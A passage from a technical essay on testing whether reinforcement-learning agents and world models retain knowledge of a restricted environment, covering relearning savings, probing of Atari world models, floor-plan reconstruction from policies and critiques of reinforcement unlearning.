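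For an agent like Plan2Explore, the tester also has to choose whether to count episodes in the environment or updates to the network. A zero-shot policy uses no new episodes but needs a lot of training in imagination. A tester worried about someone using the agent for a forbidden purpose should probably count whichever of the two is harder for that person to get.

Sekar and colleagues' few-shot scores measure performance after a fixed amount of training, so they are not savings, which are based on the training needed to reach a fixed performance. A fixed amount of training is easier to plan for, and every run yields a score even if the agent never masters the task. But if the tester allows too much training, both systems reach the top score and the difference between them disappears.

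### A worked example with five runs of each system

In an invented example, the control needs an average of 200 episodes to learn its way around room 10, and the tested robot needs 180. S is then 1 − 180/200, or 0.10. Each average comes from five training runs with different seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices). The standard deviation between runs is 40 episodes in both groups.

The standard error of the difference is 40 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 25 episodes. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.31 standard errors, or 58 episodes, to each side. The interval for episodes saved is therefore 20 ± 58, or about −38 to 78. If we treat the control's average of 200 as exact, the interval for savings is −0.19 to 0.39.

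It would be true to report that the savings were not statistically significant, but the same data are compatible with the robot needing over a third less training. With three runs of each system, as Sekar and colleagues used, the margin would grow from 58 episodes to about 91. The tester would need about 63 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 20 episodes.

It would be more useful to decide in advance how much savings the designers can tolerate, and then check whether the upper end of the interval falls below that limit. If the limit is 0.2, which is 40 episodes here, and the two averages came out exactly equal, nine runs of each system would be just enough to rule out larger savings. That many runs is practical for a small simulated robot, but could be impractical for a system that takes weeks to train.

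Some runs may not reach the required level before the tester runs out of time or money. Leaving them out would bias the result because they are the slowest. Comparing medians avoids this problem as long as more than half of the runs in each group succeed.

### Other reasons for fast or slow learning

A control with equal experience removes most of the advantage of general skill, but the two robots are seldom perfectly matched. The tester can check the match by timing both in a neutral room that neither has entered. Suppose the control takes 200 episodes in either room, while the tested robot takes 150 in room 10 and 160 in the neutral room. The tested robot's savings are 0.25 in room 10 and 0.20 in the neutral room, so most of its head start in room 10 comes from general skill.

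The neutral room also helps with the opposite problem, a network that has become bad at learning. Long training can cause this, as can a clumsy attempt to remove knowledge. (Some developers deliberately make later learning slow when they train language models.) Suppose the control finds room 10 and the neutral room equally hard, while the tested robot takes 200 episodes in room 10 and 250 in the neutral room. The tested robot's savings in room 10 would be zero, even though it learned that room in 20% fewer episodes than the neutral one, because its generally slower learning would offset the benefit of its residual knowledge.

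Exploration also affects the timing. A learned habit of avoiding the door can cancel out a robot's savings, but a control that explores badly can make the savings look larger than they are. When the task was to make a one-legged body hop, Dreamer scored 163 after 1.15 million steps with the task reward, while Plan2Explore scored 307 with 150,000 such steps. Training on data from random actions led to a score of 5, which suggests that hopping is hard to discover by chance. Part of Plan2Explore's apparent head start may therefore reflect how slowly Dreamer discovered how to hop. A tester can remove this difference by training both systems on the same recorded episodes instead of letting each collect its own.

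Changing the reward can itself affect performance. Ormrod describes an experiment by Elliott in which rats that had been running for bran mash were switched to sunflower seeds. They became slower than rats that had received seeds all along. Both groups were running for the same food by then, so a difference in knowledge of the maze is unlikely to explain the gap. An agent that keeps its old policy might have similar trouble, because its estimates of future reward still reflect the earlier conditions. Training a new policy for both systems avoids this problem.

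The last setting to check is the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the network. If it is too high, the first few updates may overwrite the old knowledge before it can help. If it is too low, neither system may reach the required level in time. Sekar and colleagues gave all their agents the same settings, which suits a comparison of exploration methods. A test for residual knowledge should try several learning rates and compare each system at its fastest, since anyone trying to recover the knowledge would do the same.

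## Probing two Atari world models, IRIS and DIAMOND

Tests that add a reward or measure how long relearning takes need new training runs, sometimes dozens. Probing takes less compute because the tester trains only a small probe and leaves the network unchanged. The studies below involved no restricted content and instead probed for information the models were free to learn, such as the position of a ball in a video game. Their results are still useful for judging the method because in several cases the probe failed to detect information that the model certainly contained.

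### How to train and score a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the use of probes on language models, where the usual task is to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. The procedure is the same for a world model. For each input, the tester pairs h, the list of numbers that one layer computes, with y, the true value of the chosen quantity. A linear probe then predicts

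ŷ = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that can also read combinations of numbers. Suppose a robot's network marked a table by switching on exactly one of two units, and switched on both or neither when there was no table. No weighted sum of the two units would separate the cases, but a small MLP could.

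For a quantity such as position, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. A negative score means that the probe did worse than that guess. The tester has to compute R² on held-out data, because a probe with enough weights can fit almost any training set. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester splits the data into five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test.

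A probe has to be trained on many facts of the same kind, so a single fact, such as whether room 10 contains a table, is not enough. For example, the tester could divide the floor of room 10 into 100 squares, use the world model to simulate a drive from the corridor to each one, and record the model's internal state on arrival. A probe trained on 80 of the squares would then predict which of the other 20 hold furniture. The drives should start in the corridor because, if the robot's camera were already in the room, the probe might succeed because of what the robot was looking at rather than what it had retained.

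### One layer, two opposite results

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models that predict the next frame of an Atari game. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens, each chosen from a set of 512, and a ten-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces the next frame by removing noise from an image. Its network shrinks the image through four encoder stages to a bottleneck, then enlarges it through four decoder stages. Skip connections pass information directly from the encoder to the decoder.

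Zhang used 10,000 frames each from *Pong* and *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and took the true positions from the game's memory. Zhang probed IRIS's image encoder and all ten transformer layers, and every stage of DIAMOND from the input layer through the bottleneck to the output. For each layer and quantity, Zhang trained a linear probe and an MLP and scored both with five-fold cross-validation.

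In IRIS, the choice of layer made little difference. The linear R² for the ball's horizontal position in *Breakout* was 0.83 at the image encoder and about 0.85 in the transformer. In DIAMOND, it was as low as −1.45 in the early encoder stages, rose to 0.81 at the bottleneck and fell again in the decoder. At one decoder stage, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the MLP probe scored 0.91.

Both probes used the same internal states and labels. A tester with only the linear probe would have reported no sign of the ball at this stage, although the MLP probe scored as high there as at any layer of DIAMOND. Zhang attributes the gap to the skip connections, which mix information into the decoder nonlinearly. The gap evidently also depends on the game, since the linear probe scored 0.95 at the same stage in *Pong*. A tester who had checked the linear probe on *Pong* and then trusted it on *Breakout*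 would have missed the ball.

Zhang compares each kind of probe at its best layer and concludes that both models represent the games in an "approximately linear" way. For the ball's horizontal position in *Breakout*, the best-layer scores are 0.85 and 0.91 for IRIS and 0.81 and 0.91 for DIAMOND. The conclusion is reasonable for the layers where the information is easiest to read, but a tester who has read only a few layers can't rely on it.

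### What the pixels already contain

Zhang ran three controls: probing the raw pixels instead of a model's internal states, probing a random model, and shuffling the labels to break their link to the inputs. The table gives R² for linear probes on *Breakout*, at the best layer for IRIS and DIAMOND.

| What the probe read | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 |
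| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 |

The paddle scores are the weakest evidence of learning, although they look like the strongest. A linear probe can find the paddle almost perfectly in the image itself, so finding it in IRIS shows only that IRIS kept that information.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this point into a criterion. They use "world model" for a description of the world inside a network, not for a network that predicts the next observation. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to read this description from the network's internal states. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the description from the input. The paddle fails this second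 condition. A similar problem would arise if a tester probed the robot while its camera was pointing at the table in room 10.

They call a description "emergent" if no simple function can read it from the output either. Since IRIS and DIAMOND have to produce images that show the paddle, their training task more or less forces them to represent it. This matters for whether networks form such descriptions unprompted, but less for residual knowledge, which is just as usable if the training task required it. Having the model produce images may even help the tester, who can look at the frames it predicts for room 10.

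The linear probe's score of −1.31 for the ball on pixels is a false negative. It makes the ball seem to pass the "learned" test, because the probe fails on pixels and succeeds on IRIS. But the ball is visible in most frames, and IRIS's image encoder yields 0.83 even though it receives only the frame and can't add information about the ball that the frame lacks. The probe on pixels probably failed because of overfitting. A colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, while each probe had 8,000 training frames. With more weights than examples, a probe can fit its training frames almost exactly and still do badly on new ones.

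The other controls have the same problem. A well-behaved probe would score close to 0 on shuffled labels, so scores around −0.5 suggest that these probes were fitting noise. The random model's score of −1.14 for the paddle is also odd, because the paddle is easy to read from pixels and a network with random weights usually preserves much of its input. The gap between 0.85 and −1.21 is therefore a poor measure of how much IRIS learned about the ball.

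The study also covers only two simple games and has only one author. The reported spreads measure variation across the five folds, not between training runs. Zhang probed single frames, which can miss motion and anything a recurrent memory carries forward from earlier frames.

### Changing the internal state

Li and colleagues argue that a probe can find information the network never uses, because when an internal state has many dimensions, some linear function of it will probably match some simple fact about the world by chance. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a probe can have a high R² even when the quantity it predicts accounts for only a small share of the variation in the internal states.

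To check whether the model uses the information, the tester can change the internal state and see what happens to the output. Li and colleagues call a description "causal" if changes to it have predictable effects on what the network does. They cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

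Zhang tried something similar on layer 5 of IRIS. The intervention shifts the internal state along the direction given by the linear probe's weights:

h′ = h + c · w/‖w‖

Here c is the size of the shift, since w is divided by its length ‖w‖. Zhang measured the change in next-token probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. At c = 40, a shift along the paddle direction changed the predictions by 0.033 and a shift along the ball directions by 0.002.

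This evidence is too weak to confirm Zhang's conclusion that the model uses these representations. Pushing an internal state further in almost any direction will tend to disturb the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. KL divergence also can't show whether the predicted ball moved where the shift implied. According to *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), an edit to a world model should produce the intended sequence of future states. The tester should also compare it with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

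For the robot, the tester could shift the internal state along the direction for "furniture on square 40" and see whether the planner now steers around that square. If it does, and a random shift of the same size has no such effect, the tester has good evidence that the planner can use the information. The knowledge may still be there even if the planner doesn't respond. Li and colleagues point out that several layers of a transformer may read and write the same information, so an effective edit may have to change more than one of them.

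### Where the agent is and what its actions will do

A probe of the current state can test whether a model encodes where a table stands, but not whether it can predict how the table will slide when pushed. Results from LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LeWorldModel*, clearly show this difference. LeWM encodes each image as a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the current one and an action. To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal, simulates hundreds of action sequences, and keeps refining those that end closest to the goal.

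One of the test tasks, TwoRoom, is a simplified version of the robot's building. A red dot has to move from one room through a door to a target in the other. Maes and colleagues probed LeWM and two other models for the dot's position and scored the probes by correlation, where 1 is perfect. LeWM and a similar model, PLDM, both scored 0.996 with the linear probe and 1.000 with the MLP. DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained vision network, scored 0.824 and 0.999. Yet when the models were used for planning, both PLDM and DINO-WM reached the target more often than LeWM, even though DINO-WM had the lowest linear probe score.

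Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWM's representation isn't the problem, and suggest that the dynamics model or the planning procedure is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, found evidence that it is the dynamics model. After they retrained the models for longer, LeWM reached the target in 74.93% of trials and PLDM in 93.73%, although an MLP could read the dot's position from either with a correlation of 0.999. When they changed only the next action from each of 512 starting points, LeWM's prediction hardly moved on average. Its encoder had located the dot, but its predictor had not learned a consistent effect of steering it. The researchers were promoting a rival model, which reached the target every time, but their result fits the gap that Maes and colleagues reported.

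The pattern in TwoRoom also appears on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working models on PushT whose probe scores differ by less than 0.03 in R², but whose success rates range from 49.3% to 92.7%.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) separated encoding from dynamics. In a simulated pole-balancing task, they gave a planner the true state as its representation and added noise to the rule that predicted the next state. Linear and nonlinear probes both stayed at an R² of 1 while the planner's reward fell. The probes couldn't have detected the damage because they read only the current state, which the noise didn't affect.

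They also found that velocity is harder to recover than position. When two of their models received one image at a time instead of three, the error in reading velocity rose from about 10% of a shuffled-label baseline to about 130%. A single image shows where the pole is but not which way it is swinging. Zhang also used single frames from *Breakout*, so the high scores for the ball's position don't show that IRIS or DIAMOND had learned where the ball was heading.

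To test for knowledge of dynamics, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compare the internal state a model predicts several steps ahead with the state it computes after those steps. They recommend checking the probe scores too, because a model can also score well on this comparison by mapping everything to nearly the same state. A tester could run the comparison on sequences recorded in room 10, using both the tested robot and a never-exposed control.

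In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) proposes a stricter sequence of tests. The tester first checks that a probe can read the quantity from real states, then that it can detect the effect of different actions on real outcomes. The tester scores the model's own predictions of those effects only if both checks succeed. On a simulated running "cheetah", three LeWM models passed the first check with R² values of 0.58 to 0.61. Their predictions of the effect of changing an action, measured five steps later, scored between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than predicting no effect. Five models of another design, PreJEPA, did not fail as badly, so the result doesn't apply to world models in general.

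Under this procedure, a model that fails either of the first two checks gets no verdict on its dynamics. The same rule would suit tests for residual knowledge. If a tester can't recover the table's position with a probe, the tester hasn't shown that the robot doesn't know how the table moves.

### Probes that learn the content themselves

Using an MLP reduces the risk of missing nonlinear information, but a probe this powerful may learn the answers from its training labels and use the network's internal states only to identify each item. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

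Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
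|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large MLP learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy says much less about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy with a linear probe than its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is which. (Zhang uses "selectivity gap" for something else, the MLP's R² minus the linear probe's.)

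In room 10, a tester could give each floor square a random label and train the probe on several simulated drives to every square. If the probe predicted the random labels on new drives as well as it predicted the furniture, its success with the furniture would be little evidence of what the robot knows. Testing on squares left out of training, as in the earlier example, keeps the probe from succeeding by memorising squares. The tester should also train the same probe on the never-exposed control, because a probe that learns the content by itself should do about equally well on both systems.

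The control task does not perfectly match the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task always gives it the same tag. Pure memorisation is the best strategy for the control task but not for real language, so the two accuracies differ for more than one reason.

Control tasks also protect only against false positives. A tester who used only linear probes because of them would get −0.27 at DIAMOND's decoder stage and miss the ball. Keeping the MLP and comparing its score with the score on a control system is safer. Zhang reports no control task of Hewitt and Liang's kind, so memorisation may account for part of the 0.91, particularly if near-identical frames fell into different folds.

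### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

The tester may have probed the wrong part of the network. In DIAMOND, a linear probe's score rose from −1.45 to 0.81 within a few stages. Some models also have several internal states at once, and which state the tester probes can matter as much as which layer. DreamerV3, a later version of the DreamerV2 agent, represents its situation partly as probabilities over categories and then samples from them. Vakalis could reliably read the current task quantity from the probabilities, but not from the sample or the deterministic part of the state.

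Where the tester records the states also matters. Li and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose system may contain a usable description of the world only in certain contexts, and they call such a description a "local" world model. For example, a robot's knowledge of room 10 might be readable while the robot plans a route past the door but not while it charges at the other end of the building.

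The wrong kind of probe can also make knowledge seem to be gone when it has only changed form. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a modified world model whose linear probe score for position in TwoRoom fell while its MLP probe score rose. If designers had made such a change to remove knowledge, a linear probe would have suggested that it was working.

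Another common problem is a shortage of labels. Under standard assumptions, an unpenalised linear probe with d weights and n training examples has an expected held-out score of roughly

R² ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ) · (1 + d / (n − d − 1))

where ρ is the R² that it would reach with unlimited data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the internal state has 256 dimensions and ρ is 0.6. With 8,000 labelled examples, the expected score is 0.59. With 400, it is −0.12, and the tester would see no sign of knowledge that is plainly there. Penalising large weights helps, but a larger probe makes the shortage worse, since, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out, it needs more data to train. Zhang could take thousands of labels from the game's memory. For restricted content, labels may be scarce for the very reason that the designers want to keep it out, and a tester looking for knowledge of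 toxic compounds would have to collect data on those compounds first.

A tester can reduce these risks by trying more layers, more probe types and more data, as long as they run the same search on the never-exposed control and compare the best scores from each.

However much researchers search, they must name in advance the content they are probing for. Zhang probed for four quantities in each game, so the results don't cover anything else that IRIS and DIAMOND may have represented. Similarly, a probe could correctly find that the robot had learned nothing about the furniture in room 10, even if the robot had learned through the window when the people in the room go home.

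## Navigation agents that reveal a map, and agents trained to forget one

A tester who can't probe an agent's network may still be able to learn something about the place where the agent trained by watching its choices. If a robot always turns left at a junction, it has probably learned that something worth reaching lies on the left. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, used choices like this to reconstruct floor plans. Their agents were small and the study is seven years old, but other researchers later used its method to check whether an agent had forgotten a place. The later results suggest that an agent's performance in a place is a poor measure of what it knows about that place.

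### Working back from a policy to a floor plan

In a preliminary example, an agent saw a small grid from above and learned to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. When the researchers removed every obstacle, the agent kept to its old route. It had memorised a path through that particular grid, so its moves still revealed where the obstacles had been.

For the main experiment, Pan and colleagues generated 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 squares and trained agents on them until learning levelled off. These agents received distances in eight directions, as a LiDAR sensor (a laser rangefinder) would measure them, but couldn't see the plan. An agent could move one square in any of four directions or stay put. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for staying put or hitting an obstacle, and 0 otherwise.

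The attacker in this study can query the policy for its action in any state but can't look inside the network. The researchers assume a worst case in which the attacker also knows the possible states and actions, the starting conditions, the reward rule and the outer walls. The attacker assumes that the floor plan resembles a real building, with exactly one goal, inner walls one square thick, and a path between any two free squares.

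The attacker then looks for the plan that best explains the policy, using this fitness score:

Score(T) = Σ Δ(π_target(s), π*_T(s))

Here T is a candidate plan, π_target is the policy under attack, and π*_T is the best policy for T, which the attacker finds by training a new agent on T. The sum runs over the states s, and Δ is 1 if the two policies agree in a state and 0 if they don't. For agents trained with DQN, a method that picks one best action in each state, the policies agree if they choose the same action. For agents trained with policy gradients, which give each action a probability, the policies agree if their two sets of probabilities differ by less than 0.02.

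A genetic algorithm searches for the plan with the highest score. It starts with random plans that satisfy the assumptions, keeps the best, and makes new ones by replacing a stretch of one good plan with the corresponding stretch of another. It then flips each square between wall and free space with a probability of 5%, and repeats. Because such searches often get stuck, the researchers ran each one from eight random starts and kept the highest-scoring plan.

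The search recovered an average of 95.83% of the squares for policy-gradient agents and 89.55% for DQN agents, or about 47 and 44 of the 49. These figures are less impressive given that a simpler search, which generated random plans for 5,000 seconds and kept the highest-scoring one, recovered 68.55% and 61.31%. A tester therefore shouldn't treat 60% as a sign that most of the plan has leaked.

### Why one policy fits many plans

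Even a perfect match between policies may not identify the floor plan, because different plans can have the same best policy. Pan and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. For example, if a charging point is due east of a robot, the best action is to drive east whether the square to the west contains a wardrobe or bare floor. As long as no useful route crosses that square, the robot's choices elsewhere can be identical in both cases.

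The candidate plans for DQN agents had higher average scores than those for policy-gradient agents, but they matched only about 70% of the true squares, while some policy-gradient searches exceeded 90%. An attacker who sees the score but not the true plan could easily have trusted the wrong result here too. Action probabilities helped because they contain more information than a single chosen action. An agent that accepts new goals could reveal even more, since a tester can choose goals that distinguish between the remaining candidates.

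If the tester already has a short list of possible environments, they don't need to search. Pan and colleagues trained 32 policies, which they call shadow policies, in each candidate environment and ran every policy in all the candidates. They recorded the mean and variance of each policy's reward in each environment, which gave 2N numbers per policy for N candidates. They then trained a simple classifier on eight of the 32 policies per candidate to identify a policy's training environment from these numbers, and tested it on the other 24.

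With five kinds of road surface in a driving simulator, the classifier correctly identified a policy's training environment 94.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With nine versions of a walking robot, it was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Policies did not always perform best in the environment they were trained in. For instance, a policy trained on a normal road drove equally well on normal, rough and very rough ones, but the classifier could still identify its training environment from its full pattern of scores.

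Shadow policies would suit a test of the robot and room 10. The tester could train several robots in the real building and several never-exposed controls in the refurnished copy, then use a classifier to determine which group the tested robot resembles. But the classifier always assigns the robot to one of these two groups, even if it resembles neither, as it may if it learned about room 10 from an old photograph that shows the furniture in another arrangement.

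### What a failed search leaves open

Pan and colleagues write that it would be almost impossible to infer the floor plan from a policy that has learned to plan its way through any environment. Such an agent reacts to what its sensors detect, so its choices reflect general skill and carry little information about where it trained.

A failed search may therefore mean that the robot navigates well everywhere and has retained nothing about room 10, or that its world model contains the layout but its policy doesn't use it. The search may also have stopped at a poor candidate, or the assumptions may have excluded the real plan, as they would if one wall were two squares thick. The reconstructed plan looks equally wrong in all of these cases.

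A masked bonus also undermines the fitness score's assumption that the observed policy is the best one for the true plan. That assumption is reasonable for an agent trained to convergence on a goal in that plan, but a robot that never had a reason to do anything in room 10 has no well-trained behaviour there to match. Neither this study nor the work on forgetting below tested an agent with a curiosity bonus, so their results apply to masked agents only by analogy.

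### Forgetting defined as doing badly

In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried to make agents forget places where they had already trained. One of their motivating cases is a navigation agent that learns the locations of restricted areas from street images. They define forgetting an environment as "performing deterioratively in that environment", reasoning that people find things quickly in a place they know well and slowly in one they have forgotten.

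Their first method, decremental reinforcement learning, sends the agent on a random walk through the environment it should forget and then retrains it on the recordings with a new loss:

L = E_forget[max Q′(s, a)] + E_keep[max |Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)|]

Q(s, a) is the agent's original estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s, and Q′ is the estimate after retraining. Each maximum is over actions. The first term lowers the agent's estimates in the environment to be forgotten, and the second discourages changes everywhere else.

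The other method, environment poisoning, trains the agent on an altered version of the environment, such as one with fake obstacles. A second learning algorithm chooses the alterations. It earns reward for changing the agent's policy in that environment while keeping its performance high in the others.

When an agent had to forget one of 20 grid-world environments, decremental learning raised its average number of steps in that environment from 19.34 to 55.8 and lowered its reward from −44 to −273.5. Its scores in the other environments changed little, and poisoning had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues interpret the drop as successful unlearning, which fits their definition.

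Ye and colleagues also retrained an agent from scratch on only the other environments. Such an agent is the standard reference in machine unlearning and also a never-exposed control. In the grid world and two other simulations, a virtual home and a 3D maze, it performed nearly as well in the environment left out of its training as the original agent had. They explain that it had learned general rules elsewhere, such as avoiding obstacles and heading quickly for the target, and could apply them there.

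Another baseline was an agent retrained on data from every environment, but with the loss reversed for the one it should forget. It did much worse in that environment. The table compares how all the agents did there.

| Agent | Had data from that environment? | Performance there |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Good |
| After decremental learning or poisoning | Yes | Poor |
| Retrained without the environment | No | Nearly as good as the original |
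| Retrained with a reversed loss | Yes | Poor |

Every agent that did badly had trained on data from the environment, and the one agent that had never seen it did well. A tester who used competence to detect exposure would have wrongly concluded that the never-exposed agent had been exposed and that all the agents in the second and fourth rows had not.

Ye and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch is not a desirable standard for reinforcement unlearning, because it doesn't make the agent perform badly in the environment it is meant to forget. That makes sense if the purpose is to stop someone from using the agent in a particular place. It makes much less sense for privacy, their stated main motive, because the retrained agent has no data from that environment to leak. For residual knowledge, their retraining baseline is better evidence against defining unlearning as poor performance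 than against retraining.

Designers might object that they don't want the robot to move around room 10 competently, however it learned to. In that case the restricted content is a skill, and the retrained agent shows that withholding one room's data may not prevent the robot from learning it. The designers would have to limit the robot's general ability to navigate or physically keep it out of the room.

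### A test that general skill can't pass

The baseline can also make the savings figure meaningless. Calculating savings means dividing by the number of training episodes the never-exposed control needs, which is close to zero if that control already navigates room 10 well.

The tester needs a task on which the control does badly. One example is to switch off the camera at the door and make the robot choose between a clear path and one that runs into the table. General skill doesn't help a robot that can't see, so a control should be right about half the time if the table is equally likely to block either path. A robot that is right much more often has probably retained something about the room.

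Ye and colleagues also applied their methods to film recommendations, treating each user as an environment. The system's accuracy for the user it had to forget fell from 92.07% to 68.63% with decremental learning and to 64.41% with poisoning. They interpret the drop as a move towards random recommendations. But the size of the drop alone doesn't show whether accuracy ended above or below that of a system never trained on this user's data, which might still predict many ratings from what other people liked. If such a system scored 65%, decremental learning would have left accuracy above that level and poisoning would have pushed it slightly below.

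### Reconstructing the forgotten grid

Ye and colleagues checked forgetting more directly with a test they call environment inference. They used the genetic search of Pan and colleagues to reconstruct the environment from an agent's behaviour before and after unlearning. If the second reconstruction is much worse, they take this as evidence that the agent has forgotten the environment.

The paper reports the result for one 5 × 5 grid. Before unlearning, the search recreated 50% of the grid, with 12 of the 25 cells wrong. After decremental learning, it recreated 20%, with 20 cells wrong. The paper describes this as clear evidence of success.

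If each cell is either free or blocked, guessing each one by coin flip gets 12.5 of the 25 right on average. The search got 13 before unlearning, so it had found essentially nothing, and there was nothing for unlearning to remove. Calling every cell free could do better than either, since it would get 19 right on a grid with six obstacles.

The low score before unlearning fits the prediction of Pan and colleagues, whose agents each learned a single floor plan. The grid-world agent had learned many environments and could handle new ones, so its choices depended less on any particular map.

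The 20% score after unlearning is harder to explain as forgetting. If each cell has two possible values, random guessing would get five or fewer of the 25 cells right only about 0.2% of the time. Reversing every guess would turn 5 correct cells into 20, or 80% of the grid, so the agent's behaviour would have revealed more about the map after unlearning than before. This calculation is weak evidence because it uses a single grid, a genetic search doesn't make 25 independent guesses, and the map may mark the target or the start separately. With three equally likely values per cell, random guessing would get five or fewer right about 11% of the time. Under either assumption, a fall from 50% to 20% doesn't show that the agent's knowledge disappeared.

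The search may also be doing badly because it looks for the map on which the agent's behaviour would be best, while decremental learning trains the agent to perform poorly. An attacker who knew this could instead look for the map on which the behaviour would be worst.

Ye and colleagues anticipate this attack and argue that randomness in the agent's choices would obscure the pattern. Randomness would slow the attacker down, but an attacker who can query the policy repeatedly can estimate the probability of each action. Pan and colleagues recovered more of the map from agents with randomized choices than from agents with fixed ones. The argument for poisoning is somewhat stronger, because a poisoned agent has learned from a false map and its choices may partly reflect the false obstacles.

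### How a bad score can give information away

On a true-or-false exam, a student who knows nothing gets about half the answers right. A student who gets every answer wrong almost certainly knows the material, and anyone can recover the correct answers by reversing them. For a choice between two equally likely options, the information that an agent's answer gives an observer is

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

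where p is the probability that the agent chooses correctly, I is in bits, and the agent is equally accurate whichever option is right. At p = 0.5 the answer gives nothing. At p = 0.8 and p = 0.2 it gives the same amount, about 0.28 bits, provided the observer knows which way the agent errs. If the robot drives into the table on four out of five tries with its camera off, an observer can work out where the table probably is.

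Ye and colleagues use a related measure, the truth ratio, which is the average probability of the wrong actions divided by the probability of the right one. The ratio is 1 for an agent that chooses at random among four directions, higher for one that avoids the right direction, and lower for a competent one. They expect a high ratio from an agent that has never seen the environment, but their own retrained agent contradicts this, because it could hardly have done so well while choosing wrong directions most of the time.

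An agent can also reveal which environment was restricted without scoring below chance. Ye and colleagues tested their unlearned agents in five environments the agents had never visited, and the agents still performed well. They performed badly in the restricted environment, although they were supposed to treat it as unfamiliar too. To behave differently there, the network must respond to something that distinguishes that environment from the others. An observer who didn't know which environment was restricted could therefore find it by looking for the one where the agent suddenly fails, even if the agent revealed nothing about the obstacles there.

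A similar problem appears on real robot arms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared edited policies with retrained ones in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. Their policies learned from human demonstrations, without reward or exploration. Of 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 taught the arm to release it in the wrong place. The researchers then tried to remove the effect of those 30.

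They measured how closely each edited policy acted like one retrained without the 30 demonstrations, and whether an attacker could tell that the edited policy had trained on them. The attack ranks demonstrations by the policy's error on them, since policies usually make smaller errors on their own training data. A score of 1 means the attack perfectly separates the removed demonstrations from ones the policy never had. Retrained policies averaged 0.639, not the 0.5 expected from chance, because the sample was small. Without that comparison, a tester would have wrongly taken a score of 0.639 as evidence that a policy had trained on the removed demonstrations.

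One edit taught the arm the correct movement at the point where the bad demonstrations went wrong. The arm then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, up from 5 before the edit, while the retrained policy succeeded in all 20. But the attack still scored 1.000. The edit had changed a short part of the movement and left the rest of the memorised demonstrations unchanged.

Another edit trained the policy to make larger errors on the removed demonstrations, much as decremental learning lowers performance in a chosen environment. After 300 training steps, the attack's score had fallen to 0.557, so the evidence appeared to be gone. But the policy's error on those demonstrations was 1.59 times that of the retrained policies. The attack uses only the order of the errors, so it can't detect when they are too large. Li and colleagues regard the excess as evidence that someone edited the policy, but not as proof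 that the original memory survives. The result also varied with the original policy. When they repeated the procedure on two others, the attack still scored 0.913 and 0.863 at the end.

Li and colleagues then combined the measurements and compared the edited policies with 19 retrained ones. Every edited policy they checked this way was more unusual than all 19, which gives a p-value of 1/20, the lowest this test can produce. They say the test can refute a claim of deletion but can't certify one. Their attack also looks for signs of particular training data, so a policy could pass it and still have usable knowledge it learned from other data.

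### Which agent to compare with

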